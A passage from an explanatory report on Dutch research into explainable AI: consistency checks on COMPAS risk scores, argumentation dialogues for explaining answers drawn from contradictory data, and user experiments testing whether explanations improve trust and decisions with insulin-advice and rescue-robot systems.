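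The reply works, but it concedes Bench-Capon's main point that the same intermediate factor can be stronger in one case than in another. According to Prakken and van Woerkom, an earlier defence by Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, had not addressed that point. The drawback of the reply is that somebody must now decide how tidy a room is, and here the model's defenders supplied the numbers. Prakken and van Woerkom also say they lack the expertise to judge whether the model fits actual common law. The dispute matters less for explaining AI than it might seem, because both sides want explanations to include intermediate concepts. Prakken and van Woerkom reasonably add that anyone who explains decisions with such concepts should apply them consistently.

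### Checking COMPAS against itself

The extended models also allow outcomes on a scale, so the group could use them to examine COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and in 2016 accused the program of racial bias. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it, but a consistency check needs only its inputs and outputs. The check also avoids the objection about justification because it makes no claim about how the program works.

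Van Woerkom and colleagues used 11,671 rows of ProPublica's data. The inputs were age, age at first arrest, sex, number of prior offences, and whether the person had a partner. The program's scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were only 0% to 14% consistent, depending on the score, its format and the method of ordering the dimensions.

The researchers attribute this to missing inputs. COMPAS also uses information that ProPublica could not get, such as information about drug problems and education. If the 30-year-old woman in the earlier example had a serious drug problem and the 25-year-old did not, a score of 4 for the younger woman might be reasonable.

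The measure itself also makes the figures look worse. A case counts as inconsistent if it conflicts with even one of the thousands of others. In Prakken and Ratsma's telecom data, fewer than half of the cases were consistent, but removing the worst 11% made all the rest consistent. Van Woerkom suspects that a few odd scores could have a similar effect in COMPAS, since other researchers had found defendants with many prior offences and low scores.

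COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores. Here the researchers had roughly the right inputs, and consistency was far higher, at 84% with the raw risk scores and 100% with decile scores, which rank a person from 1 to 10 against a reference group. These figures depend on sensible orders, and consistency with decile scores fell to 22% when the researchers used linear regression to set the orders.

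The rise from 84% to 100% should have been impossible, because converting raw scores into deciles loses detail but should keep people in the same order. The researchers found one man with a raw score of 0.14 in decile 7 and another with a score of 0.11 in decile 8. They concluded that some scores in the dataset had been converted incorrectly, an error that earlier studies seemed to have missed.

In a 2025 sequel, whose results are also in the dissertation, van Woerkom proved two theorems that sharpen these findings:

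- **Linear models are always consistent.** This covers any model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a score with a function that only rises or only falls. If each dimension's order matches the sign of its weight, a person who is at least as risky on every dimension gets at least as high a total, and so at least as high a score.
- **Coarser inputs never raise consistency.** Grouping values into bins creates more ties. More pairs of cases then become comparable, which gives more chances for a conflict.

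The developers of COMPAS say that its risk scores come from linear regression models of this kind. The theorem on linear models therefore offers a way to refute this claim without seeing the program, but only with all the inputs. On an extended version of the data, the raw risk scores were 0% consistent. Van Woerkom still considers missing inputs the most likely cause, but COMPAS may instead use age non-linearly, as Rudin and colleagues have argued.

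The theorem on coarser inputs confirms that something was wrong with the deciles. Van Woerkom's dissertation concludes that COMPAS used different reference groups, which the 2024 paper had considered unlikely, partly because the two men in the example were fairly close in age (23 and 31). Van Woerkom linked every two assessments that could not have come from the same conversion scale, then looked for the smallest number of groups into which the assessments could be divided so that no two in the same group were linked. General reoffending and failure to appear needed at least three scales each, while violent reoffending needed one. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although the algorithm that formed them had no information about sex.

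This explains the two men's scores. On the scale of the largest group, 0.11 falls in decile 8. On the scale of the next largest, which is almost entirely male, 0.14 falls in decile 7. Each conversion may have been correct, but the dataset does not record which scale applied to whom. Many studies, including ProPublica's, have compared decile scores as if they were all on one scale. Finding the separate scales in a dataset that researchers had studied for years is the project's best evidence that the a fortiori constraint has practical value. However, it helps people who audit a system more than a defendant who wants to know the reason for a score.

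### The plan and the dissertation

The dissertation largely meets the plan's aim of explaining outputs using only the training data. The hierarchical models are a step towards using expert knowledge, but van Woerkom did not connect them to the explanation method. That method still handles only yes-or-no outputs, so it cannot explain a COMPAS score of 7. The Dutch police use related models of a fortiori reasoning in systems that handle fraud reports and classify suspicious web shops.

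The explanation method lacks two-way interaction with the user, who only reads the result of a dialogue between two imaginary players. Van Woerkom writes in the last chapter that generating argumentative dialogue was not the focus of the thesis.

Utrecht University's plan also included validating the explanations in experiments with users. The dissertation contains proofs and computer experiments but no user study. Prakken and Ratsma had not done one either, but they cited a study by other researchers suggesting that people see decisions as less just when the explanation refers to cases than when it takes another form. They suggested that this might be because people understand such explanations better, which only further experiments could settle. The dissertation's last chapter lists seven directions for future work, from order theory to bail data, but none is a user study.

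## Explaining in dialogue, and what happens when users are tested

Other researchers connected with the Centre have worked on interaction with users and experiments on them, both of which van Woerkom's dissertation left out. Loan Ho and Stefan Schlobach at VU Amsterdam turned arguments into dialogues. Researchers in Delft and at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, tested explanations on people.

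### Contradictory information in the Centre's own projects

For *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios* (2022), Ho, de Boer and colleagues sent a survey to 26 of the Centre's projects, and 21 replied. They also interviewed seven of the respondents. They found that 14 of the 21 projects had to deal with contradictory information.

The contradictions have various causes. A lifestyle app may have recorded both that its user wants to eat healthily and that the user wants fast food right now. A scheduling assistant books a meeting for 10am, and then the manager falls ill. Biographical dictionaries give different birth dates for the same person. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single wrong date could make every possible answer derivable.

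Ho and colleagues treat the conflicting pieces of information as arguments. Each argument consists of some facts and a conclusion that follows from them, and two arguments conflict if accepting both would break a constraint. The scheduling example has two arguments: the meeting is on because Tim, the manager, booked it, and the meeting is off because Tim is ill. They conflict under the constraint that a meeting cannot be both booked and cancelled for the same time. If a user asks why the meeting isn't happening, the system can answer with the second argument and the constraint.

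The researchers judged that they could model 10 of the 14 projects in this way. Of the other four, two used data that do not easily become arguments, such as images or search logs, and two had no formal representation of their knowledge yet. The researchers were judging whether the information could be written as arguments, and building the systems was still future work. They also acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far such explanations make a system more transparent or trustworthy to users.

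An example in the paper shows why this needs investigating. A user asks when the Dutch statesman Johan Rudolph Thorbecke died, and the system answers 14 October 1860. The user then asks why the answer isn't 10 October, which is also in the data. (Both dates are wrong, as Thorbecke died in 1872.) The system replies that a person cannot have two dates of death. The user is satisfied with this, but he shouldn't be, because the reply doesn't explain why the system chose 14 October over 10 October. The same constraint would rule out 14 October if the system had started from 10 October.

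Explanations in the lifestyle project are meant to make users more likely to follow the system's suggestions, which is a different aim from helping them judge whether those suggestions are good.

The Centre partly funded the survey.

### Is Victor a researcher?

*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) presents a more complete method for explaining answers drawn from contradictory data. Older methods give the user a set of facts that supports the answer and a set that conflicts with it, but leave out the reasoning that connects these facts to the answer. This method instead generates a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent of the answer.

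Their example is a university where teaching assistants can be neither researchers nor lecturers. In the data, Victor teaches two courses, KR and KD, and is also a teaching assistant for KD. A user asks whether Victor is a researcher.

| Move | Claim | Facts and rules behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Victor is a researcher. | He teaches KR, which is a graduate course. Anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor, and full professors are researchers. |
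| Objection | Victor is a teaching assistant, so he can't be a researcher. | He is a teaching assistant for KD, which is an undergraduate course. Anyone who assists on an undergraduate course is a teaching assistant. |
| Answer | Victor is a lecturer, so he can't be a teaching assistant. | He teaches KD, and anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer. |

The opponent has no reply and concedes. The answer has defeated the objection and reinstated the original reason, as in the dispute over Mary's bike.

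However, someone arguing that Victor is a teaching assistant could also win, because the constraints work in both directions. If lecturers can't be teaching assistants, then teaching assistants can't be lecturers. The system therefore concludes only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher.

This has an exact meaning. The data contain five facts: Victor teaches KR, he teaches KD, he assists on KD, KR is a graduate course and KD is an undergraduate course. Remove facts until the rest are consistent, without removing any unnecessarily. There are three ways to do this:

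- Drop the fact that Victor assists on KD.
- Drop the fact that KD is an undergraduate course.
- Drop both facts about Victor's teaching.

Victor is a researcher in the first two versions of the data but not in the last. Ho and Schlobach call an answer "possible" if it holds in at least one version and "plausible" if it holds in all of them. The "surest" answers follow from the facts that all versions share. Here the only such fact is that KR is a graduate course, which does not involve Victor.

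Ho and Schlobach proved that the proponent in their dialogues can win exactly when the claim is acceptable by the chosen standard. The system can therefore use the dialogue to compute the answer as well as to present it. This is an advantage over the case-based dialogues, which defend a model's output without access to its workings. Victor's dialogue is both an explanation and a justification. But the method works only for systems that reason from explicit facts and rules, so it can't explain what a neural network did.

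The dialogue could still mislead a user, because it ends with the opponent conceding that Victor is a researcher when the system has established only that he may be one. A user who saw only this dialogue would probably be too confident that he is. Also showing the dialogue that the other side can win would help, but it would give the user more to read. Ho and Schlobach describe their explanations as "arguably more intuitive" than the older kind, but a proof cannot show whether readers find them so.

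### Explaining insulin advice

Experiments on explanation can measure at least four outcomes: whether users like the explanation, trust the system, understand it, and make correct decisions. A user may score high on one and low on another. Trust is also worth separating from following advice, because trust is an attitude and people may follow advice for other reasons.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured several of these outcomes in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. A fictional system gave advice that depended on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. There were three conditions:

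- **No explanation:** participants saw only the advice.
- **Rules:** participants also saw the condition behind the advice. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and say that it would have advised a normal dose above 30.
- **Examples:** participants also saw two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice had been correct and a different one in which other advice had been correct.

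Both kinds of explanation are contrastive, as the Centre's agenda recommends. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the results about rules and examples do not depend on how well any particular program generates them.

The first experiment tested how well people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones, predicted what the system would advise, and picked the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor, although people without explanations were already right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. Rules also increased people's sense that they understood the system, compared with no explanation, but how well people thought they understood it had practically no correlation with how well they predicted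 its advice (-0.007).

In the second experiment, the system was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during practice. They then made 30 more decisions with its advice. People who received rules or examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who received no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

According to the paper, explanations persuaded people to follow the advice "even when incorrect". This would be overreliance, but the researchers counted all the advice people followed and did not test the wrong advice separately. The effect on wrong advice can still be partly worked out, because there were only two doses to choose from. Following one more piece of right advice adds a correct decision, and following one more piece of wrong advice removes one. If explanations lead someone to follow six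 more pieces of advice and the number of correct decisions stays the same, three of the six must have been wrong.

Overreliance is a reasonable interpretation of these results, but the experiment does not show it directly. The number of correct decisions rose slightly with explanations. The rise was not statistically significant, but with about 15 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. If the improvement was real, less of the additional advice people followed was wrong.

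The system's design suggests why the explanations did so little to improve people's decisions. The system used the wrong thresholds for some factors. For example, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. A rule that gave the threshold as 31 would have described the system accurately without showing that 31 was wrong, so participants had to discover the error from the feedback. Several said the explanations were useful but lacked a causal rationale, and van der Waa and colleagues think this lack is the main reason performance did not improve.

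The participants were healthy volunteers, and people with diabetes might be harder to persuade because they know how their own bodies react. TNO funded the study, which is connected to the Centre through Mark Neerincx. He works at TNO and Delft and co-wrote the 2020 agenda.

### Working with robots

Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman of Delft also supervised Ruben Verhagen's doctoral research on teams of people and robots. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 72 people carried out simulated search and rescue tasks with a virtual robot. Depending on the group, the robot was silent, reported what it was doing, also explained why, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and to what was relevant. Each person did one task in which the work was split and another in which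 the person and robot depended heavily on each other, because the robot could not carry critically injured adults.

People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that this increased their workload. Most of this benefit came from communication in general rather than explanations in particular. Explanations also led people to rely on the robot more, which is good only if the robot is reliable. When the person and the robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that always explained itself improved people's awareness of the situation compared with the silent one. The paper's abstract reports no improvement in team performance from explanations.

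A later in-person experiment tested explanations that might make people rely on a system less. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people supervised simulated firefighting robots. The human-robot team sometimes faced a morally difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue a critically injured victim. The robot predicted how morally sensitive the decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and either made it or left it to the human, who could always overrule this allocation. Each participant worked with both a less autonomous robot, which handed over decisions it scored above 3.5, and a more autonomous one, which handed over only those it scored above 5.

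All participants saw the options and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing else. Another saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the prediction, calculated with SHAP. The remaining group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the robot's competence or morality. But people who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot than people in the other two groups did. With the more autonomous robot, they did this more often as the decisions became more sensitive, a pattern that did not appear with the SHAP explanations.

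Verhagen and colleagues suggest that seeing the consequences helped people adjust their trust and take responsibility. This is plausible, and several participants gave human control and responsibility as reasons for stepping in. However, people who take back a decision do not necessarily make it well. The explanations had no effect on the share of victims rescued, although most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement. They also had no significant effect on the overall score for "meaningful human control", which combined measures such as awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot and sense of responsibility.

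Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although the less autonomous one left 71% of decisions to the human and the more autonomous one left 19%. The researchers considered a sensitivity of 4.2 the right point for handing over a decision, because people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with machines deciding above that level. By this standard, participants should have taken back every decision from 4.2 upwards that the more autonomous robot had kept, but they took back only 27% of them.

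Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes a small test with a physical robot in a mock-up of a building. The robot suggested three places to go next, showed its reasons in a chart, and drove to the one the user picked. Four people tried this system and also steered the robot themselves with a joystick. All four felt that the system with suggestions gave them more control and was easier to control. They also crashed less with it (a median of 0.5 crashes, against 3 with the joystick), but they found fewer of the victims in the 15 minutes available (a median of 33%, against 75%). This suggests that people may prefer a system with which they get less done, but four people are far too few for firm conclusions, and the two systems differed in much more than their explanations.

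### How the results compare with the agenda's claim

The experiments do not support the agenda's claim that explanations consistently improve users' trust and judgement. Trust increased in the search and rescue tasks when the robot communicated, but explanations did not affect it in the firefighting tasks. The insulin study, which came closest to testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, found no significant improvement. With or without explanations, its participants overestimated the system's accuracy, putting it at 75% on average when it was 67%.

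Research from outside the Centre is mixed as well. Some experiments have found that explanations do not improve people's reliance on AI, and that examples make them more likely to accept wrong advice. But *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, a much larger experiment with 501 people, found a benefit. Participants made decisions about mushrooms with help from an AI system that classified them. Some saw which parts of the picture had influenced the system, some saw the most similar examples, and some saw the concepts the system had detected. The examples generally improved people's decisions the most, though the effects varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification.

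The results may differ from those of the insulin study because users could check the mushroom examples. Someone who sees a photograph of a similar mushroom can compare it with their own and notice that the stems differ. People in the insulin study saw examples of similar days when the same advice had worked, which were reassuring but gave them little to check. If this is right, the case-based explanations from Utrecht should help most when users know enough about the subject to see where the precedent differs from their own case. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction or a dialogue like the one about Victor.

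The Centre's PhD project on justifications, which Utrecht University advertised in 2025, is about team norms, the shared rules for how team members should behave. Davide Dell'Anna of Utrecht and Tielman supervise it. The project aims to build AI agents that learn these norms through interaction, use them in decisions, and can both give and request justifications. For example, a rescue robot that passed a mildly injured person might say that the team helps the critically injured first, and it might ask a human colleague who did the opposite to explain why.

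If the norm guided the robot's choice, the robot's justification would also be a true explanation. The plan includes ways to measure how justifications affect trust and team performance, so the researchers could see whether the two rise together. The position lasts four years, so the full results are unlikely before 2029, the Centre's final year.
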